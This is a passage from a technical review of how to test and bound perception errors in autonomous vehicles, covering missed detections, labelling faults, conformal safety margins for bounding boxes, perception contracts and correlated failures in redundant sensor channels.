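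The Markov chains reproduce runs of misses, and the visibility levels account for some of their causes. But each chain uses only the previous frame and treats all objects in the same cell alike. A chain fitted to the pooled results of the detector with the always-missed signs would understate that detector's failure rate more than twentyfold. The labels are also half a second apart. The shortest harmful interruption in the stopped-car example lasts 0.48 seconds, so it could begin and end between two labels.

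Zhu and Feng's model, MIDAR, uses the positions and sizes of surrounding vehicles, and an estimate of how many laser beams reach each vehicle, to predict whether CenterPoint will detect it. A car behind a truck therefore tends to stay undetected until one of them moves, whereas simpler traffic simulations remove vehicles at random. Given one detected and one missed vehicle from nuScenes, MIDAR rates the detected one as more detectable 86 per cent of the time. Its inputs do not include paint or weather, so it cannot reproduce persistent misses caused by either.

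Both models omit false alarms. Zhu and Feng justify the omission by saying that false alarms are rarer than misses, but their own nuScenes results contain 2.65 false alarms and 3.30 misses per frame. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) includes false alarms, in the form of phantom objects, among six kinds of error in 9,661 simulated crossings of a junction without traffic lights. Phantom objects, missed vehicles and delayed information all significantly raised the odds of a collision. The paper's framework doesn't require error rates measured on a real detector, so its results help rank kinds of error but don't give a crash probability.

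Nascimento and colleagues also describe models with a longer memory, including recurrent neural networks trained to generate realistic sequences of errors. These may capture persistence better than a two-state chain. Engineers should still check that the simulated run lengths match the recorded ones, because a model can reproduce the average miss rate and still generate runs that are too short or too long.

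### Faults in the test data

The objects that are hardest to detect may be missing from the labels. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) labels an object only if at least one lidar or radar point fell on it. Failing to detect an object that returned no points therefore does not count as a miss, even if the car was about to hit it. For the sign detector, the budget allows about one persistently missed sign in 6,700, so even a few unlabelled signs could hide a violation. Testers should take the list of objects from a source independent of the sensors under test, such as an airport map or drone footage.

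Missing labels can also make a detector look worse than it is. Motro and Ghosh noticed that one apparent false detection in their KITTI recordings was a real vehicle that nobody had labelled. The scoring software can be wrong too. Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados found that the official code for their dataset miscalculated the vertical overlap between boxes, which inflated the scores.

Low labelling rates are easier to deal with. The nuScenes cameras take 12 images a second and the lidar makes 20 sweeps, but annotators labelled only two moments in each second. At that rate, the sign detector's 1.2-second window would contain two or three labelled frames. Caesar and colleagues report that, in a preliminary analysis, object positions could be interpolated reliably between labels, and they published the unlabelled frames. Testers can therefore run the detector on every frame and compare its output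 with the interpolated positions.

Test results also look better than they should if the test set shares scenes with the training data. Two frames taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a random split by frame partly rewards memorization. Motro and Ghosh removed the frames belonging to their test scenes before training their detectors. Even splitting by scene may not be enough, because the 1,000 nuScenes scenes come from only 84 drives. For the sign detector, the safest split is by airport.

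Caesar and colleagues chose the scenes in nuScenes because they were interesting, which is sensible for training but distorts the average miss rate. Suppose a detector misses 8 per cent of objects by day and 20 per cent at night. Its average miss rate would be 9.4 per cent on nuScenes, where 11.6 per cent of frames are from night scenes. In a fleet that drives at night 30 per cent of the time, its average miss rate would be 11.6 per cent. Testers can correct for this by weighting each condition's miss rate by how often the condition occurs in service.

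These frequencies can also drift after deployment. Software that looks for drift usually compares a sliding window of recent data with a reference set. Successive windows overlap, so their results are correlated. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) simulated a drift detector that was set, assuming independent results, to raise a false alarm once every 1,000 steps on average. The actual average interval differed from 1,000 steps, and the gap grew with window length.

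### Searching for obstacles the network overlooks

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) proposes a statistical test for a network's residual error probability, the chance that it still misclassifies an obstacle after training. Its example is a camera system that detects obstacles in front of driverless freight trains.

They first divide the images that the network classifies as obstacles into classes. Two images belong to the same class if gradual changes can turn one into the other without changing the network's output along the way. Testers then draw obstacle images at random from a large database until they have seen every class at least once, and repeat this many times. This is a version of the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets somebody has to buy to complete a set of cards. If class $i$ has probability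 $p_i$ and there are $\ell$ classes, the expected number of draws is

$$E(X) = \int_0^\infty \left(1 - \prod_{i=1}^{\ell}\left(1 - e^{-p_i x}\right)\right)dx$$

For ten equally common classes, this is about 29 draws.

Next, the testers suppose there is one more kind of obstacle, which the network always mistakes for clear track. They choose a probability $p_u$ for it, add it to the formula as an extra class, and work out how many draws would almost certainly include it. If they extend the test to that length and no such obstacle appears, they conclude with the chosen confidence that the network has not overlooked any kind of obstacle that common. If many images fit none of the known classes, they retrain the network, calculate new classes and start again.

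Gleirscher and colleagues present this as an alternative to counting errors in a random sample, which takes too many images when errors are rare. But the rare class still determines how many images are needed. If $p_u$ is $2 \times 10^{-4}$, a 95 per cent chance of drawing it at least once takes about 15,000 images, the same as the direct test of the sign detector. The benefit is instead better coverage of the network. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues argue in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) that testers must consider the network's internal structure to show that they have exercised all of it.

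The conclusion holds only if testers can calculate the classes, which involves replacing parts of the network with smooth approximations. They must also draw images independently from a database that contains each kind of obstacle about as often as trains encounter it. Drawing more images won't turn up a kind of obstacle that nobody has photographed on a track.

The test also treats each image separately, so it does not measure how long an error lasts as the train approaches. Suitable data is hard to get even for single images. Peleska and colleagues wanted to study aircraft taxiing, take-off and landing, but turned to freight trains because the specifications and data sets for aircraft were insufficient.

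## Safety margins for errors of position and size

A detector can report a pedestrian in every frame and still cause a collision if its box is too small or in the wrong place. The planner treats the space outside the box as free, so the car may hit any part of the pedestrian that the box doesn't cover. Unlike a miss, this kind of error leaves the system with a detection it can correct, and the simplest correction is to enlarge the box.

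Intersection over union (IoU), the usual measure of how well a predicted box fits, does not show whether the box is safe. It is the area that the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. A box that covers only the left 60 per cent of a pedestrian has an IoU of 0.6. A box that surrounds the pedestrian completely but has twice their width and height has an IoU of only 0.25, yet a car that stays outside it cannot hit them. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021) therefore calls a detection safe only if the predicted box contains the whole labelled box.

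Accurate detectors often draw boxes that leave out part of the object. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) tested YOLOv5, a widely used detector, for a landing system that needs the whole runway inside the box to find the runway's corners. The detector's average precision was 96.9 out of 100 when boxes only had to overlap the runway well, but 0.8 when they also had to contain all of it.

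### Enlarging every box

Cheng and colleagues add a step between the detector and the planner that enlarges every predicted box during operation. To set the amount, they measure how much wider and taller each predicted box in the training images would have to be to cover the labelled pedestrian, and take the largest width and height ratios. In their illustration, one pedestrian needs a box 1.9 times as wide and another needs one 1.2 times as tall, so the system enlarges every box by both ratios, including boxes that were accurate.

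Cheng and colleagues also wrote the safety argument as logical formulae and checked it with a theorem prover, a program that accepts a conclusion only if it follows from the stated premises. They started with the premises that the enlarged boxes cover every label in the training data and that the training data represent the operational design domain. These were not enough to prove that the boxes always cover the pedestrian, because a label might not enclose the whole person. If an annotator cuts off an outstretched arm, a box can cover the label but not the arm. The proof succeeded once they added the premise that labels enclose pedestrians and the rule that if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C.

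The proof is sound, but its premise about the training data is very hard to satisfy. To keep the example simple, Cheng and colleagues assume that anything true of every training image is also true of every image in the domain, which no finite data set can establish. The ratios will probably also be too small unless engineers measure them on images kept out of training.

Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022), in *Unaligned but Safe*, calculate the worst case from geometry instead. If the IoU is at least $\alpha$, enlarging the predicted box about its centre by the following factor always covers the object:

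$$k = \frac{2-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

The worst case is a box that lines up with one edge of the object and stops short of the other. If the IoU is 0.5 and the object is 2 m wide, the box is 1 m wide and its centre is 1.5 m from the object's far edge. To cover the object, the box's half-width has to grow from 0.5 m to 1.5 m, a factor of 3.

### What a wider box costs

Schuster and colleagues compared this worst case with the factors that a detector needed for cars in simulated street images. To see how much these factors would restrict driving, suppose a car 1.8 m wide drives between two rows of parked cars that are 4 m apart. Each parked car is also 1.8 m wide, and the detector places every box perfectly.

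| Basis for the factor (IoU of at least 0.5) | Factor | Added to each side | Free gap left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average needed | 1.08 | 0.07 m | 3.9 m |
| Average plus six standard deviations | 1.78 | 0.70 m | 2.6 m |
| Largest measured | 2.26 | 1.13 m | 1.7 m |
| Geometric worst case | 3.00 | 1.80 m | 0.4 m |

With the largest measured factor, the gap looks too narrow and the car stops, although it has more than 2 m to spare. With the average factor, the car drives through easily, but any parked car that needs a larger factor will stick out of its box.

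The factor of 1.78 has some statistical support. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most one value in 36 can lie more than six standard deviations from the average, whatever the distribution. But one in 36 is far above the budget of $2 \times 10^{-4}$ for the aircraft's sign detector. Meeting that budget under the same inequality would require 71 standard deviations, or a factor of about 9, three times the geometric worst case.

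Planners usually keep a fixed distance from obstacles, and this buffer can replace part of the enlargement. It helps most with small objects. For a pedestrian whose predicted box is 0.5 m wide, a 0.5 m buffer on each side covers the geometric worst case. For cars, Schuster and colleagues found that the same buffer only reduces the enlargement factor from 3 to 2.87, because they allow for a 7 m car standing diagonally across the view.

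A taller box can also make an object seem closer. If a system judges distance from apparent height, a box 1.2 times the correct height makes a car 41.6 m away appear to be 34.7 m away. The approaching car in the earlier stopped-car example would then begin its gentle braking about 0.6 seconds early. This does little harm when the obstacle is real, but the car may also brake needlessly for parked vehicles beside its path.

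### Choosing the margin from a calibration set

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing a margin that covers the object with a stated probability. Engineers reserve $n$ labelled objects that the detector has not trained on, called the calibration set, and measure how far each one extends beyond its predicted box. They sort these distances from smallest to largest and use the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the margin, where $\alpha$ is now the accepted probability of failure.

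With 99 calibration objects and $\alpha = 0.1$, the margin is the 90th smallest shortfall. A new object from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so there is at least a 90 per cent chance that the margin covers it. This holds for any detector and any distribution of errors, as long as the calibration objects and the new object are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely.

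Small failure probabilities require large calibration sets. For a failure probability of $2 \times 10^{-4}$, engineers need at least 4,999 objects, and with exactly that many, the margin is the largest shortfall. If they calibrate the four sides of a box separately, they have to divide the failure probability among the sides, which raises the minimum to 19,999.

*Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) tested such margins on three driving datasets. It allowed a 10 per cent failure probability per side, which guarantees that at least 60 per cent of the enlarged boxes cover their objects. The measured share was 72 to 75 per cent, partly because the guarantee adds the four sides' failure probabilities as if no box ever failed on two sides at once.

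Scaling each margin by the detector's estimate of its uncertainty gave clear objects smaller margins than blurred ones. On KITTI, this raised the average IoU between the enlarged and true boxes from 75 to 80 per cent, but lowered coverage from 75 to 72 per cent. In a version that also allowed for uncertainty about the type of object, halving the failure probability per side raised coverage from 76 to 88 per cent but reduced the IoU from 77 to 70 per cent. Even then, about one detected object in eight stuck out of its enlarged box, so these margins are still far from adequate for a safety budget.

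In *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) found on everyday photographs that bounding boxes had to grow by about 58 per cent to cover 95 per cent of objects completely, but by only 6 per cent to cover 95 per cent of the objects' area. The smaller margin is risky for a vehicle, because the uncovered 5 per cent may be the part of a pedestrian nearest the car.

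The guarantee is also only an average over all objects. If one pedestrian in ten is far away, a margin with 90 per cent coverage could cover 95 per cent of the near ones and only 45 per cent of the far ones. Engineers can calibrate each distance or object type separately, but each group then needs its own large calibration set.

### When frames depend on one another

Successive frames of the same object tend to have similar position errors, so they are not exchangeable with frames from a new encounter, and the ordinary guarantee can fail. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023), which compares such data to students sampled from several classrooms, restores the guarantee by calibrating on whole groups. For example, 5,000 frames from only 100 approaches to a sign cannot support a failure probability below about 1 per cent for a new approach, although 5,000 exchangeable frames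 would be enough for $2 \times 10^{-4}$.

Frames within an approach are also ordered, since the sign grows as the aircraft gets closer. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) offers a version that does not require observations within a group to be exchangeable.

A vehicle's margin must hold throughout an encounter, which a guarantee for a single frame does not ensure. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Perceive With Confidence* for a four-legged robot walking among chairs. For each simulated calibration room, they found the smallest margin that would cover every chair from every sampled viewpoint. They then applied conformal prediction to these worst-case margins, one per room.

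The robot needed a margin of 0.73 m on each side to be safe in 85 per cent of new rooms. Calibrating on the average over viewpoints gave a margin of only 0.02 m. In trials with 30 real arrangements of chairs, the robot stayed safe in 90 per cent of the trials when it used the larger margin, but hit a chair in half of the trials when it used the smaller one.

A new margin changes the robot's route, so the robot sees the chairs from positions that may have been rare in the calibration data. A margin based on the worst viewpoint remains valid on any route because it covers every viewpoint.

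The margin blocks a lot of free space at first. A chair 0.5 m square becomes an obstacle almost 2 m square. Eight chairs would block 31 of the test room's 64 square metres if their boxes did not overlap, while the chairs themselves cover 2 square metres. Dixit and colleagues reduce the blocked area by blocking only the space that every frame so far has marked as occupied. In a room where the margin holds from every viewpoint, each chair lies inside all of its boxes, so it also lies inside their overlap. If the guarantee covered only single frames, this method would be dangerous, because one box that fell short would permanently remove part of a chair from the map. The method also assumes that obstacles do not move.

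Changing the shape of the margin can also save space. For flight in enclosed spaces, *SCORE* (2026) fits margins to the outline of an obstacle, because boxes and other simple convex shapes waste free space around irregular ones.

### When conditions change

A safety margin calibrated in clear weather is not guaranteed to hold in rain. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested a related guarantee for lidar detectors. Their system rejects detections whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold, to keep wrong or badly placed boxes below a set share of the accepted detections. They chose thresholds in one condition and used them unchanged in another.

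When every frame was counted as independent, the share exceeded the limit in some cases at long distance and in rain. But frames within a recorded sequence depend on each other, so each sequence should count as one observation. By that count, neither KITTI nor nuScenes contained enough sequences to show whether any limit was met or broken. A guarantee for rain will therefore probably need recordings made for the purpose.

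Recalibrating the margins in the new condition can restore the guarantee. Ries and colleagues applied a detector trained on one dataset to another. Their fixed margins still covered 72 per cent of objects because they had recalibrated the margins on the second dataset. Recalibrating for the road would require labelled data from every condition and a reliable way to tell which condition the vehicle is in.

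### Perception contracts

A single margin for all situations has to be large enough for the worst one. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) warn that such uniform bounds can make the resulting safety guarantee drastically conservative. In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, they let the error bound vary with the system's state, such as its position and speed.

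A perception contract also describes errors as a function of the true state. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it as a map $M$ that gives, for each true state $x$, a set $M(x)$ of possible perception outputs. The contract has to meet two conditions:

- the real output always lies in $M(x)$, in every environment the contract covers;
- the controller keeps the vehicle safe whichever output in $M(x)$ it receives.

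A contract between perception and control can set a limit on perception error. Perception engineers can test on recorded data whether errors stay within the limit, while control engineers prove that the system is safe if they do, without having to analyse the neural network. For example, a contract might state that the perceived distance to the vehicle ahead is within 15 per cent of the true distance. The control engineers then have to show that the car brakes in time even when every reading is 15 per cent too long.

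### Correcting the perceived state

The contract limits the perception output for a given true state, but during a drive the controller knows only the output. Miao and colleagues therefore work backwards, estimating the set of true states that could have produced that output, and the controller acts on the riskiest one. With the 15 per cent contract, a reading of 20 m could come from a vehicle between 17.4 and 23.5 m away, so the car brakes as if the distance were 17.4 m.

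They prove that this keeps a vehicle safe if its controller is safe under perfect perception, the true state is always in the estimated set, and any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. The last assumption is reasonable for distance, since braking hard enough for a vehicle 17 m away is also enough for one 23 m away. It is less convincing for steering. If a car might be 0.5 m left or 0.4 m right of the lane centre, steering right to correct for the left-hand position would move the car further off course if it is actually on the right.

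Miao and colleagues tested the method in a driving simulator, where a car had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. They combined three road shapes, three steering controllers and six kinds of weather, five of them with rain and fog, to make 54 scenarios. The car finished all of them safely with perfect perception, but with the learned perception it left its lane or hit the vehicle ahead in all 45 scenarios with rain and fog.

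The correction made 33 of those 45 scenarios safe. Compared with perfect perception, it added 2.8 per cent to driving time on average, and between 1.0 and 5.2 per cent in individual scenarios. Some of this delay is unnecessary, since the correction also slowed the car by 1.0 to 4.6 per cent in clear weather, when the car would have been safe without it.

In the other 12 scenarios, the car still could not finish safely. Miao and colleagues found that the true state was sometimes outside the estimated set, so the proof did not apply. They had trained a network on about 5,000 pairs of true states and perception outputs to estimate the set, and on separate test data the set contained the true state only 91.2 per cent of the time.

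The failures also depended on the controller. Nine of the 12 occurred with one steering controller and none with another, although the roads, weather and perception software were identical. A likely reason is that each controller steers the car through different states, and the estimated sets are less accurate in some of them. If so, engineers would have to recheck a contract whenever they change the controller.

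### Errors that no margin covers

Enlarging boxes and using a contract to correct distances cannot account for objects that the detector misses. Many published coverage figures count only detected objects, so they can overstate how many objects a margin covers. If a detector misses 10 per cent of pedestrians and a margin covers 95 per cent of those it detects, the margin covers only 85.5 per cent of all pedestrians.

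Andéol and colleagues account for missed objects by calibrating the minimum score at which the detector accepts a box before they calibrate the margin. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) applied the first step to road images, with a limit of 20 per cent on misses. With a minimum score calibrated on clear days, the detector missed 28 to 36 per cent of objects at night. Calibrating the score separately for night brought misses back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. No planner could drive with that many, so missed objects need other remedies, such as combining frames or adding sensors.

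Margins also fail for errors larger than those in the measurements. If the system places a stopped car 60 m away when it is 30 m away, making the box 1.2 times as tall only reduces the estimate to 50 m. The factor of 3 holds only if the IoU is at least 0.5; at 0.3, the worst case requires a factor of 5.7. Tests commonly count a box with such a poor overlap as a false alarm and its object as a miss, so the margin is calculated without these errors. Engineers therefore have to include them in the budget for misses.

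## Redundant sensors and models

A channel is a complete path from sensor to output that can do the perception job by itself, such as a camera with its own detector and tracker. If a vehicle has two channels and reacts when either reports an object, it fails to react only when both miss the object. Suppose each channel misses the object in 1 per cent of encounters after its tracker has combined the frames. If the misses are independent, both channels miss it in $0.01 \times 0.01$ of encounters, or one in 10,000. Two mediocre channels can then replace one excellent channel, and engineers can test each channel's 1 per cent miss rate with a few hundred encounters.

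The calculation changes if some encounters are hard for both channels. Suppose 1 per cent of encounters are hard, perhaps because a pedestrian in dark clothes is half hidden by a parked car. Each channel misses half of the hard encounters and 0.5 per cent of the rest, so it still misses about 1 per cent overall. The probability that both miss is

$$0.01 \times 0.5^2 + 0.99 \times 0.005^2 = 0.0025$$

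or about one encounter in 400, which is 25 times as often as before. Neither channel influences the other in this example. But when one channel misses an object, the encounter is probably a hard one, so the probability that the other also misses rises from 1 per cent to 25 per cent.

### When the same cases are hard for both

Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s, when they hoped to make programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out how often such programs would fail together. In terms of perception, let $\theta(x)$ be the difficulty of encounter $x$, meaning the probability that a channel built by a given process will miss it. Two channels built separately by that process both miss $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all encounters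 gives

$$\Pr(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta)$$

where $p$ is the average miss probability and $\operatorname{Var}(\theta)$ is the variance of the difficulty. In the example above, $p^2$ is 0.0001 and the variance is 0.0024. A variance is never negative, so channels built by the same process are on average no better than independent ones, and they are equally good only if every encounter is equally hard.

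Eckhardt and Lee's theory suits neural networks fairly well. It assumes that each program is a random draw from all the programs a process could produce, and training the same network twice from random starting points is close to that. But the formula gives an average over possible pairs, so a particular pair may do better or worse.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs built by different methods. If methods A and B have difficulties $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, then

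$$\Pr(\text{both miss}) = p_A\,p_B + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The covariance is negative if the encounters that are hard for A tend to be easy for B. Suppose 1 per cent of encounters are hard only for a camera and a different 1 per cent are hard only for a lidar, with the same miss rates as before. Both sensors then miss the same encounter about once in 13,400 encounters, slightly less often than if their misses were independent.

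Positive covariance between two channels' misses can raise the joint miss rate far more than negative covariance can lower it. If each channel misses 1 per cent of encounters and the misses are independent, both miss one encounter in 10,000. Negative covariance can at best reduce that rate to zero, while positive covariance can raise it to one in 100. Even with diverse sensors, a few encounters that are hard for both can undo much of the benefit. If one encounter in 1,000 is hard for both the camera and the lidar, and each independently misses half of those, they add one joint miss per 4,000 encounters.

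### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and every program had to pass 200 random tests. In 1984, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

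The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were correct on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together. If failures had been independent, we would expect only about 126 such inputs, given the programs' individual failure rates. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs failed together far more often than this tenfold excess suggests. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on all of them, so using the Californian program as a backup would not have prevented any of those failures. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been 0.3.

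About half of all the faults occurred in more than one program, and these shared faults came from similar misunderstandings. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision of the task. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line.

Redundancy still helped. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report in *Modelling software design diversity* that systems taking a majority vote of three of these programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some of the three-program systems were less reliable than some of the single programs. They also describe an experiment by Anderson and colleagues in which a second program masked about 70 per cent of the first one's failures. That improvement is worthwhile, but much smaller than it would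 be if the two programs failed independently.

The interceptor programs were at most about 1,000 lines long, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Unlike those programs, which were written to a specification, neural networks learn from examples. But a gap in the training data could cause two networks to fail in the same way, much as a shared misunderstanding led these programmers to make the same mistakes.

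### Allowing for common causes

A common-cause failure occurs when one cause, such as a power cut or mud across the windscreen, disables several channels. Engineers often allow for this with a beta-factor, $\beta$, the share of each channel's failures that also affect the others. For two channels,

$$\Pr(\text{both miss}) = \beta p + (1-\beta)^2 p^2$$

With $p$ at 1 per cent and $\beta$ at 10 per cent, both channels miss about one encounter in 925. The common-cause term, $\beta p$, accounts for more than 90 per cent of those misses.

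For hardware sensors, engineers commonly set $\beta$ between 1 and 10 per cent, depending on how well the channels are separated. These values are probably too low for perception errors. When $p$ is small, $\beta$ is roughly the share of one channel's misses that the other channel also makes. That share is 25 per cent in the example with hard encounters, and it was about 30 per cent in the experiment by Anderson and colleagues.

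Gottschalk and colleagues use the correlation $\rho$ between the two channels' errors instead, which gives a similar formula for small $p$:

$$\Pr(\text{both miss}) \approx \rho p + p^2$$

If two channels with independent errors had to meet the sign detector's budget of $2 \times 10^{-4}$ together, each could miss one sign in 71. If their errors had a correlation of 0.25, each could miss only one in about 1,250. A single channel would need a miss rate only four times lower than that to meet the budget alone.

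A third channel is harder to assess. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) discusses work by Berk and colleagues on redundant sensors and describes two statistical models. The binomial model assumes that sensor errors are independent. The beta-binomial model, which is unrelated to the beta-factor, allows for dependence by letting the error probability vary from case to case. The table compares these models with the beta-factor and the hard encounters, for channels that each miss about 1 per cent.

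| Model | Both of two channels miss | All three channels miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (binomial) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Beta-factor of 25% | 1 in 390 | 1 in 400 |
| Beta-binomial, correlation 0.25 | 1 in 390 | 1 in 960 |
| 1% hard encounters | 1 in 400 | 1 in 800 |

The last three models make almost identical predictions for two channels, so measuring two channels could not show which model is right. But their predictions for adding a third channel range from almost no benefit to cutting failures by more than half. Engineers who want to claim a benefit from a third channel need to measure all three together.

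### How many channels have to agree

Two channels can reduce misses or false alarms, depending on how the system combines them. The next table is for hypothetical channels that each miss about 1 per cent of encounters and raise a false alarm on 1 per cent of occasions when nothing is there.

| The vehicle reacts if an object is reported by | Misses, if independent | Misses, with 1% hard encounters | False alarms, if independent |
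|---|---|---|---|
| its only channel | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| either of two channels | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 50 |
| both of two channels | 1 in 50 | 1 in 58 | 1 in 10,000 |
| at least two of three channels | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 3,400 |

Two-of-three voting seems a good compromise if errors are independent, because it cuts both kinds of error more than thirtyfold. When some encounters are hard, however, it only halves the misses. If each channel has an even chance of missing an object, a majority of three also has an even chance. If each channel missed 60 per cent of the hard encounters, a majority vote would miss 65 per cent, slightly more than a single channel.

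Whether a system should react to one channel or wait for both to agree depends on which error does more harm. The SMIRK emergency brake can ignore camera alarms that its radar does not confirm, because a driver is still watching the road. A driverless car has no such backup for missed pedestrians, so there is more reason for it to react to either channel. It can also slow gently when one channel detects an object and brake hard when both do.

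Some systems stop when redundant components disagree. Knight and Leveson mention Swedish railway signalling around Gothenburg, where signals turned red if two programs gave different results. A red signal delays a train, but a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new hazard.

Voting on objects is also harder than voting on yes-or-no answers, because the system first has to decide which boxes belong to the same object. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) measures the best result a combination of detectors could achieve. For each image, it calculates the share of inferences that all the detectors get wrong, then subtracts the average share from one. A real voter will usually do worse, because it cannot tell which detector is right. If one detector finds a pedestrian and two do not, the result counts as a success under this measure, but a majority vote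 misses the pedestrian.

### How different the channels are

The easiest second channel to build is the same network trained again from a different random starting point. Using a different network design, separate training data or a different sensor takes more work. Gottschalk and colleagues compared these options using small networks that classified handwritten letters and small photographs. The table also shows how often both networks were wrong on the same input, calculated from their correlation and average accuracy.

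| Difference between the two networks | Error correlation: letters | Error correlation: photographs | Both wrong: letters | Both wrong: photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| starting weights only | 0.71 | 0.74 | 6.5% | 23% |
| network design | 0.71 | 0.74 | 6.5% | 23% |
| training data | 0.58 | 0.66 | 6.5% | 26% |
| all three | 0.58 | 0.65 | 6.5% | 26% |

Changing the design made no difference. Using separate training data lowered the correlation but also made each network less accurate, so the two networks were wrong together just as often on letters and more often on photographs. A lower correlation is therefore not enough to show that a system has become safer.

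Gottschalk and colleagues also trained networks to avoid each other's mistakes by adding a penalty for giving the same wrong answer. A heavy penalty lowered the correlation on letters below 0.3, but accuracy fell from 91 to about 72 per cent. A lighter penalty raised the accuracy of the combined answer by almost one percentage point, from 93.5 per cent.

Adding more networks of the same kind did little to close the gap. Five separately trained networks were all wrong on the same letters about 4 per cent of the time. If their errors had been independent, all five would have been wrong on about one letter in 170,000. Some of the letters were probably too ambiguous for any network to read.

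Giving the networks different inputs worked better. In another experiment, five networks each received a view of a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, and the average correlation between their errors was about 0.25. Each network alone was right 70 to 82 per cent of the time, but at least one of the five was right 97 per cent of the time. These digits are much simpler than real sensor data, and the networks were small even by 2021 standards. But the stop-sign simulations described earlier also suggest that different inputs help, since five different detectors using the same camera images all failed when an ambulance hid part of the sign.

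Cameras, lidars and radars differ from one another much more than five views of a digit do. Darkness blinds a camera but hardly affects a lidar, which supplies its own light. However, these sensors do not all provide the same information. Cassel and colleagues, cited in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026), call this incomplete multisensor redundancy. The 2026 paper argues that engineers should judge redundancy by the capabilities and failure conditions it covers instead of counting sensors. A radar can confirm that something is beside a taxiway, but it cannot read "No Entry". An aircraft with a camera and a radar therefore has two channels for obstacles and only one for signs. Coverage can also vary around the vehicle, so a car might have three channels ahead and one to the side.

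Different sensors can also fail for the same reason. A parked van can hide a child from both a camera and a lidar mounted together on a car's roof. Training labels may also cause shared failures. Because the nuScenes labels leave out objects that returned no lidar or radar points, a camera network trained on them is not rewarded for detecting such objects and may learn to ignore them.

Testing can also make channels more alike. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, analyse the effect of correcting two programs after testing them. If both programs go through the same tests and developers fix every failure perfectly, each program becomes more reliable, but all the remaining failures lie among the untested cases and may overlap more. Two perception teams that keep retraining on the same list of difficult scenes could have this problem.

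Keeping teams apart also has drawbacks. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 airliner because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and that communication helps to catch mistakes in the requirements.

Few public figures show how often cameras, lidars and radars miss the same objects on real roads, so a developer usually has to measure this on its own recordings. Comparing two channels' outputs is an easy way to find errors, because whenever they disagree, at least one is wrong. But a comparison can't reveal an object that both channels missed, so testers still need an independent list of the objects present.

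### Mobileye's separate subsystems

Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has argued against merging all sensor data from the start. It proposed one subsystem that drives using only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar. Engineers would validate each subsystem separately, which takes far less driving than validating one merged system to the full safety target.

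Suppose each subsystem makes a dangerous error in one hour out of 10,000. If the errors are independent, both subsystems fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours. The table shows how this rate changes with the correlation between their hourly failures.

| Correlation between failures | Both subsystems fail once in |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million hours |
| 0.0001 | 50 million hours |
| 0.01 | 1 million hours |
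| 0.25 | 40,000 hours |

At a correlation of 0.25, the second subsystem makes the car only four times as reliable. The main evidence for a low correlation is that the sensors work on different physical principles. This is a good reason to expect fewer joint failures than with two cameras, but it does not show that the correlation is near 0.0001.

Gottschalk and colleagues calculated that showing the correlation to be as low as each subsystem's failure probability takes roughly as much data as testing the complete system directly. In this example, that is at least 270 million hours. Separate validation therefore saves driving only if the developer can justify independence in another way. It also makes weaknesses in the camera subsystem easier to find, because the lidar is not compensating for them.

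Mobileye later described a scheme with three components, called primary, guardian and fallback. The primary produces an output, such as the path of the lane ahead, and the guardian checks whether it is acceptable. If it is not, the system uses the fallback's output. The scheme extends majority voting to outputs such as paths, on which three channels would rarely agree exactly.

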